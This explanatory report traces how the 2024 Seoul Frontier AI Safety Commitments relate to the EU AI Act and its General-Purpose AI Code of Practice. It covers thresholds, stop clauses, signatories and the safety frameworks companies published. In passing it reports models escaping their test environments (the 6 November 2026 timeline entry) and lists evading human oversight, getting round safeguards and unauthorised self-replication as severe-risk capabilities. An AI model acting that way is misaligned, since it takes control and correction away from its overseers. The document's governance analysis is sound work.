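# From the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

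## The pledge, the law and the code

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about the most capable AI models. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, made them on 21 May 2024 at a summit co-hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, and the number later rose to twenty. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would manage severe risks from its own models. Nearly fourteen months later, the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must also write such a framework, and the Code is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding. Whether the Code made the duty to write a framework stronger, weaker or both depends on details of wording and enforcement.

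### Frontier models and safety frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the current limit of what such models can do. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a chess program only plays chess. The companies' pledge, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies the term to highly capable models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, so a model at the frontier in May 2024 can be far behind it two years later without having changed.

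In a safety framework, a company states which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it will do when a model comes near that level. Meta calls its version a Frontier AI Framework, xAI a Risk Management Framework, and Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, compares the documents of twelve companies. It describes common components that include capability thresholds, security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model; anyone who copies them has the model), safeguards on the model's use, and conditions for halting deployment.

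Suppose, for example, that a company worries its models could help criminals break into computer networks. It writes in its framework that a model reaches the cyber threshold if, without human help, it takes over a simulated corporate network in more than one out of ten attempts. The company then gives each new model a hundred attempts. One model succeeds three times, and the company releases it. The next succeeds fourteen times, so engineers put its weights under tighter security, block requests for attack tools and open the full version only to vetted security firms. The company then judges how much risk is left.

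If little risk remains after safeguards are applied, the company may still release a model that crosses a threshold, because the Seoul commitments define a threshold as the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable *unless adequately mitigated*. The stop clause, the promise not to develop or deploy the model at all, applies only if the safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its account of the EU's version that companies set the line beforehand so that they cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a deployment decision. This constraint is real but limited, because in the example the company chose the simulated network and the one-in-ten line, ran the test itself and marked the result. The Seoul text also allows the company to revise its framework, provided it explains the change in public.

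### Three instruments

The Seoul commitments are a statement by companies, announced by two governments. The text describes them as voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking them. Some who welcomed the pledge thought this made it incomplete. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it (UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

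The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is legislation. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or guides a surgical robot, but one chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of use. That chapter binds any provider that places such a model on the EU market, and a provider cannot opt out without leaving that market. The European Commission stresses that this applies wherever the provider is based.

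The Code of Practice falls between the pledge and the law. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission calls it a voluntary tool that independent experts drew up in a process with many stakeholders. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models at large. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies that stayed out of the Seoul pledge took on no duty in its place, but those that do not sign the Code must still meet the AI Act's requirements and show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply.

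### The models that the AI Act singles out

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to a "frontier model" is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, a small subset of general-purpose AI models.

The larger class covers models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, uses the amount of computation in training as a working test. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the threshold is 10²³ floating-point operations for models that can generate language, images or video. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

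Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria for designation include the number of users and the model's access to tools. SpringLex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* quotes the legal definition of high-impact capabilities, which is almost the same as the Seoul wording. It covers capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

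Since that is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for the larger class. A provider can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

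Compute is a useful measure because a company can know the figure before it has tested anything. It remains a proxy, and the legislators knew that the threshold would become outdated. Recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, provides for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. In July 2025 CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it. None of them is near the frontier now. A model's training compute stays the same when better models appear, so it can remain in the legal class after it stops meeting the Seoul definition.

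Providers in this class carry four duties under Article 55(1), here condensed from the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and a record of the results.
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
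3. Keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
4. Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for its physical infrastructure.

"Systemic risk" is defined separately as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that can spread at scale along the value chain and has a significant effect on the EU market, because the model reaches so many people or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

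This language is broad, and CSET found it unclear what an instruction to "assess and mitigate" means in practice. The four duties do not mention a safety framework, a threshold or a stop clause. The Code adds them, and a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard replaces it.

### Hard law, soft law and the degrees between

In ordinary legal usage, soft law means norms without legal force, and hard law means binding, enforceable norms. The Seoul pledge is plainly soft law, and the AI Act is plainly hard law. The Code doesn't fit either category well, because signing it is voluntary but the Act gives it a legal function.

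Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, use a finer scale. They treat law as hard when its obligations are legally binding and precise and a third party has authority over them, and as softer the more any of these properties weakens. Hardening is movement towards the hard end. Parties often prefer soft arrangements because they are easier to reach and work better under uncertainty, so Abbott and Snidal do not regard them as failed hard ones.

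A companion article by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, defines the three dimensions:

- *Obligation* means that a rule legally binds those who accept it, so that their conduct is open to scrutiny under the general rules and procedures of law. An unconditional duty ranks highest. Below it come duties with escape clauses, then exhortations and recommendations, and at the bottom an explicit statement that nobody intends to be bound.
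- *Precision* means that a rule defines without ambiguity the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. At the low end, nobody can tell whether a given act complies.
- *Delegation* means that third parties have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. Courts with binding jurisdiction and agencies with central enforcement rank high, and a mere forum for negotiation ranks low.

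The scheme was designed for treaties between states, but it can be applied to companies with little difficulty because its definitions extend to "other actors" and its model of hard law is the domestic statute. Applying it to the invented cyber threshold gives the following results.

| Dimension | What would count as hardening | What would count as dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The company breaks the law if it releases a model above the line without the safeguards. | The promise acquires a "where feasible", or an exception for when a rival has released a similar model. |
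| Precision | The text fixes the simulated network, the number of attempts and the tools that the model may use. | "More than one attempt out of ten" becomes "a significant ability". |
| Delegation | An authority can demand the test results, decide for itself whether the model crossed the line and block the release. | The authority loses access to the results, or may only comment on them. |

The dimensions vary independently. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was binding but general, and the Montreal Protocol two years later made the rules precise without giving anyone much authority. A text can also gain on one dimension while losing on another, so there may be no single answer to whether it has become stronger or weaker.

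Low precision also matters less when delegation is high. The early competition rules of the European Economic Community were mostly vague, but the European courts, the Commission and the Council developed them into a rich body of law. Where no institution has that authority, the parties bound by a vague rule usually end up interpreting it themselves. The broad wording of Article 55 could be developed into detailed law or left to the companies it regulates to interpret, depending on how the AI Office and the courts use their authority.

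The scale does not measure one kind of dilution. If the company raised its line from one attempt in ten to nine in ten, the rule would be just as binding, precise and well supervised, but it would demand far less. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave stringency and compliance out of their definition, so both have to be judged separately from legal form.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on whose legacy the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* promises to build.
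- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments. Their frameworks are due by the next summit, in France.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force. The European Commission applies its provisions in stages.
- February 2025: The Paris summit takes place. On 7 February the British government adds further organisations to the list of signatories, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
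- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code.
- 2 August 2025: The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.
- 27 July 2026: The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the AI Act, enters into force. Its main effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).
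- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains its enforcement powers over model providers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.
- 24 August 2026: The AI Office sends providers its first formal requests for information, which the lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, analyses on 2 December.
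- 6 November 2026: The AI Office puts further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped their test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen discloses this to reporters in Lisbon, according to the Portuguese news site ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: The AI Office briefs the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports.

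## What the companies promised in Seoul, May 2024

Governments had collected safety promises from AI companies twice before the Seoul summit, in Washington from July 2023 and in London that October. The Seoul pledge repeats the Washington promises in short form and builds on an idea the British government proposed in London. Both rounds also showed how hard it is for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its promises.

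### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promised to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. None of the eight commitments mentions a threshold or a duty to stop. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

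In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments on evidence they had made public by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in about three-quarters of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53.3% (54% in the abstract of the published version). OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

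The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The results section also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores: OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and nobody else met more than one.)

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it hasn't described. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. Some high scores are just as doubtful. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The 54% therefore measures how much an outsider could confirm, and the companies' actual conduct may have been better or worse. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since nobody was assigned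 to monitor them and much of the wording was too vague to test.

### Bletchley and the first three frameworks

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas. The first area listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was "responsible capability scaling". A company that practises it decides in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it will slow down or pause. These decisions are the core of a safety framework, and the government had described them seven months before Seoul. The UK Government's press release of 27 October 2023, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, describes the list of practices as a point of reference that no one was required to enact as policy.

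In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices that the UK government had recommended. Anthropic scored highest with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each), OpenAI (74%), Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%). These scores rate what the companies wrote, not what they did, and the reviewers call their own work quick. They also found that only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's.

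Three such documents existed by the time of the Seoul summit, and METR compared them in August 2024. They had the same purpose but set their thresholds differently.

Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into safety levels, with stricter precautions at each level, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories handling dangerous germs. A model could reach the third level by succeeding at half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic at first left the higher levels undefined, and in the policy it compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the British request, the company singled out its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models.

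OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated models from low to critical in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and could further develop only models that scored high or below.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "Critical Capability Levels", levels of ability at which a model may pose heightened risk without safeguards. One was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. OpenAI instead based its limits on release on the risk that remained after safeguards. A pledge that all three companies could sign had to allow both approaches.

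### What the preamble adds

The companies' promise to publish a safety framework is in the pledge's preamble, rather than in the eight numbered paragraphs that are its best-known part. They agreed to follow the commitments and to show how they had done so by publishing a framework "focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. AGORA's copy of the preamble also lists eight "current best practices", which are the White House commitments, shortened but in the same order. Nine of the original sixteen signatories had already made those commitments in Washington.

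The preamble also lets companies change course if they publish their reasons. This clause applies to their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the pledge's three outcomes. Because it refers to the numbered paragraphs, a literal reading fixes only the outcomes, which are very general: companies manage risks effectively, are accountable, and are appropriately transparent. Everything more specific, including the promise to stop, counts as an approach that a company may revise in public. A narrower reading lets companies change their methods but still requires them to do what each paragraph describes, and no one has authority to decide between the two readings.

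### Managing the risks: paragraphs I to V

Companies "will" do what the opening sentence of each numbered paragraph describes, but most of the detail that follows is only what they "should" do.

Under paragraph I, companies will assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle. They must do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". They should consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, again "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations. Outside testing was already in dispute. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

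Under Paragraph II, each company will set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close its models are to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. Companies can define thresholds using capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, so all three existing frameworks fitted the definition. The only general requirement is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

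Companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. The pledge does not define "trusted actors", and a company can consult its government and still set different thresholds. A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. By this definition, the United Kingdom, which co-hosted the summit, was home to none of the signatories, since Google DeepMind in London belongs to an American company. The French firm Mistral AI was the only signatory whose home government was in the European Union.

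Under paragraph III, companies will "articulate" how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds. Examples include changing how a model behaves and putting robust security around unreleased weights. Security no longer helps once a company publishes its weights, as Meta had just done with Llama 3, because anyone can then copy the model. The company therefore has to decide before release whether the model's risks are intolerable.

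Paragraph IV says what happens at the threshold, and it holds the stop clause. It has three steps:

1. Companies set out explicit processes that they "intend to follow" if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold.
2. These include processes to continue development and deployment only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.
3. "In the extreme", companies commit not to develop or deploy the model at all, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

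The third step is the strongest promise in the pledge. It covers development as well as release, though Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described the thresholds the next day as points beyond which companies "won't release their models". It makes no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead with something equally dangerous. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt in particular. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure.

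The clause's strength in practice depends on who decides whether its conditions are met. If hackers got past the invented company's block on attack tools within hours of every fix, the clause would forbid the company to release the model or develop it further. But the company itself judges whether a better fix is possible, and it can also move its cyber line from one successful attack in ten to three in ten and publish its reasons. The words "in the extreme" are also ambiguous. They may mean only that stopping is the last resort, or they may limit the promise to extreme cases. The UK government leaned towards the second reading when it told the press that the clause applied "in the most extreme circumstances".

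In Paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the preceding commitments, to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards, and to "take into account" what these recommend. The paragraph sets no level of spending and does not commit companies to following the recommendations.

### Accountability and transparency: paragraphs VI to VIII

The second outcome, that companies are accountable, contains only paragraph VI. In it, companies commit to adhering to paragraphs I to V, keeping their internal governance under review, and assigning roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources". This makes staff accountable to managers, and perhaps managers to a board, but it doesn't make the company accountable to anyone outside it.

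In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the preceding commitments, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The second exception is narrower than an ordinary confidentiality clause, because a company cannot withhold a trade secret just for being secret. It must weigh the harm to itself against the benefit to the public, though it makes that judgment itself. Companies should still share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

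Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involves none of them can comply by saying so, though that disclosure would still be useful to critics.

### Who signed and who did not

The four companies that later joined the original sixteen were NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, according to MLex (2025).

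| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The list was wider than the White House's, which had no Chinese, Korean, Emirati or French companies. Some important developers still did not sign, including DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had sent NVIDIA's share price down shortly before the February update. Alibaba and Tencent did not sign either, although both had invested in companies that did. Seventeen Chinese developers made a separate set of safety commitments in 2024, including a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" (*Towards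 Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025)). Six companies on the White House list, among them Apple, Palantir and Stability AI, never joined the Seoul pledge. Some of the six do little work on frontier models, so their absence matters less.

### No monitor, no sanction, no common threshold

The Seoul pledge was easier to check than the White House commitments because each company promised to publish a particular document by a particular date. It also had no clause ending the promise once regulation arrived, so becoming subject to the AI Act does not release a company from its Seoul promises.

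The Seoul pledge made it hard to check whether a company follows its safety framework, the same flaw that Wang and colleagues found in the earlier pledge. It did not assign monitoring to any government or independent body. Companies promised transparency, but they did not have to report regularly, paragraph by paragraph, on what they had done. Vague frameworks make checking harder still, because a reader cannot tell whether a company has broken a promise that could mean several things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in the frameworks that followed the pledge.

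A company that broke the pledge risked only its reputation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework in November 2025. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, had, like Bengio, seen the pledge from the start as a step towards law. He said that it helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation" (UK government).

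The third gap was the lack of a common threshold. If two companies set different thresholds and tested equally dangerous models, one might have to stop while the other carried on. The cautious company would then lose business without making the world much safer. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, argued at the time that thresholds needed to be "interoperable", so that safety at one company also protected everyone else.

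### The governments' promise on thresholds

Governments took up this problem on the second day of the summit. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The statement is more specific about the dangers than the companies' pledge, and names two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One is meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or replicating without permission.

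According to the UK Government's press release on the statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". In the signed text, which is weaker, ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. They did not promise to adopt a threshold or hold any company to one, and the text does not call the thresholds shared. In their declaration the previous day, which the European Union also joined, leaders had only "noted" the companies' commitments.

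The two promises could still have worked together. Under paragraph II, companies' thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. If governments had agreed on a threshold for, say, help with biological weapons, companies would have had to adopt it or explain why they had not. If they adopted it, the stop clause would have applied at a threshold set by governments. But China took part in the ministerial discussions without signing the statement, so an agreement among the signatories would not have covered Zhipu.ai.

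## The Paris deadline, February 2025

The companies that signed in Seoul had to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by the following month. The other eight, including all three Chinese companies and France's Mistral AI, still had not by the end of the year. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies had also agreed to release details of their thresholds before the summit, so a company that published on time but named no threshold had met only part of the commitment.

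### Who published, and when

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit and only had to keep them current. Google DeepMind updated its framework just before the deadline. Its researcher Anca Dragan announced the new version in a post of 4 February 2025, which DevX reproduces. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and the Korean internet company Naver published their frameworks in 2024, Magic before it joined the pledge.

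Most of the others waited for the deadline. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon published in the days around it. Cohere (2025) announced its framework on 11 February, the second day of the summit. xAI released only a draft, and the copy that METR links to has 20 February in its file name. NVIDIA was probably the last of the twelve to publish, because it is missing from an early-2025 edition of METR's index of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but METR included it in a comparison that March.

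| Signatory | Document | Date or status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | By May 2024 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 |
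| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Announced 11 February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of its existing AI governance | No framework for severe risks by December 2025 |
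| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework | Not on METR's list of frameworks in December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | None by December 2025 |
| Zhipu.ai | None | None by June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | None | None by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | None by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | None | None by December 2025 |
| 01.ai | None | None by December 2025 |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, grades only two of the eight companies. It reports that Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, has no published framework. It advises Mistral to publish "a full safety framework", which leaves open whether Mistral has a partial one. A company could have written a framework under the EU's Code and sent it only to the AI Office, in which case it would appear on neither list.

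### Why the counts differ

Some writers count only the sixteen original signatories, while others count all twenty. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen on 19 February and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides the same results into six companies that met the pledge, four that partly met it and six that fell short.

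These figures are consistent with METR's. Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework and six had not. Of the four that joined later, Magic and NVIDIA had published one and MiniMax and 01.ai had not, which brings the totals to twelve with a framework and eight without. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also gives the figure of eight. The four partial cases presumably include Meta and xAI, since the Midas Project included both in its group of ten although both had published something.

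The figure of eight also depends on what counts as a framework. METR's December 2025 list names only six companies with nothing, and puts IBM and Samsung in a separate note. In March METR described their documents as "similar" to the twelve, so a generous count could reach fourteen. A strict count could fall below twelve, because the companies promised a framework focused on severe risks, and METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise domain-specific risks rather than catastrophic ones. It isn't obvious why Cohere's document should count when Samsung's does not.

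The eight companies that failed to publish come from China, the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so the failure was not mainly a Chinese one. At least one signatory from each of these countries except China and France did publish.

### What the new frameworks contained

METR's March 2025 comparison is the most systematic record of what the companies wrote. In 2024 METR had identified nine components in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For the comparison, it checked the other companies' documents for the same nine. G42 and Microsoft had all of them. Meta and Amazon each lacked one, while Cohere and NVIDIA had only three.

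All twelve companies said they would update their frameworks. Eleven promised to secure model weights, and eleven promised safeguards on deployed models. Nine said when or how often they would test, and ten described some form of oversight. Only seven said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. If a weak test makes a dangerous model look harmless, a threshold offers no protection.

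The table below gives METR's findings on the nine companies that had no framework before Seoul, for the components closest to the pledge's requirements.

| Company | Risks covered | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated AI research, self-replication | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
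| Naver | Loss of control, misuse | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
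| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI (draft) | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes | No | No | No |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, mass discrimination | No | No | No | No |

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the first one, so it is not a detached observer. Its comparison also measures how closely the newcomers' policies resemble those of the first three companies, which is not quite the same as whether they kept the pledge. NVIDIA, for instance, sorts its models by capability, intended use and degree of autonomy. METR finds no capability threshold in this system, but the Seoul text lets a company define thresholds by the context of deployment.

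Six of the nine newcomers set capability thresholds, some much more usable than others. Microsoft rates models on a four-step scale. For weapons of mass destruction, a model rates "medium" if it gives some help to an expert with a doctorate who is developing a known threat, and "high" if it meaningfully helps someone with an ordinary science education to develop and deliver one. A model crosses G42's biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon. Magic described its capability levels as illustrative and promised to write detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models. xAI came closest to setting numerical thresholds, but its draft described only thresholds and metrics that "could be used".

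Most of these thresholds specify when the company should act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. Amazon, for example, promises "appropriate safeguards" for a model that crosses its threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which the industry body published three days before the Paris summit, also treats a threshold as a sign that the company needs to take additional action. The Seoul definition allows for this with the words "unless adequately mitigated", but a company that never defines adequate mitigation has not specified the level at which risk becomes intolerable.

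**Explanations.** The pledge asked companies to explain how they had chosen their thresholds. Microsoft defended describing its thresholds in words because this allows flexibility while frontier risks are still poorly understood. According to DevX, Meta thought the science of testing was too weak to support definitive numbers. Both companies gave reasons for not using numbers, but these don't explain why a company drew its line at one level of danger rather than another. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies defined their risk tolerance weakly, often using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

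The Seoul stop clause covers both development and deployment, but among the newcomers only Meta, G42 and Microsoft had conditions for halting both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had them, bringing the total to six of the twenty signatories. Amazon and Naver would halt deployment, Magic would halt development, and METR found neither promise from Cohere, xAI or NVIDIA. Even a written promise may leave a company much discretion. Stelling and colleagues report that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who would make the final decision.

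These tallies involve judgment. In its December 2025 edition, METR credits xAI with conditions for halting deployment, which may reflect the revised framework xAI had issued by then. It also credits NVIDIA with conditions for halting development and Cohere with deployment safeguards. METR's index records no new version of either company's document, so METR had apparently changed its reading of the existing text.

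**Outside involvement.** The companies had promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders played. METR's "oversight" column doesn't show this clearly because it combines internal and external arrangements. Meta takes advice from outside researchers when it rates a model, but its senior managers review that advice. Cohere has an independent firm try to break into significant new models before it deploys them, which tests security but gives the firm no say over what risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight largely absent across the twelve companies, and seven gave internal auditors no role either.

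### Two frameworks compared: Meta and Cohere

Both companies published in the same fortnight under the same pledge, yet they wrote very different documents.

Meta starts with a set of catastrophes. For each one, it describes scenarios in which someone could cause it, then identifies the abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible. One catastrophe is the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small cell learns enough to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. In another, a similar cell can carry out difficult laboratory protocols consistently.

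If volunteers with little training failed at harmless versions of those protocols using a search engine but succeeded using Meta's new model, Meta would rate how much the model had helped. If it rated the risk high, it would restrict access inside the company and delay release until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If it rated the risk critical and could not mitigate it, it would stop development, which closely follows the Seoul stop clause.

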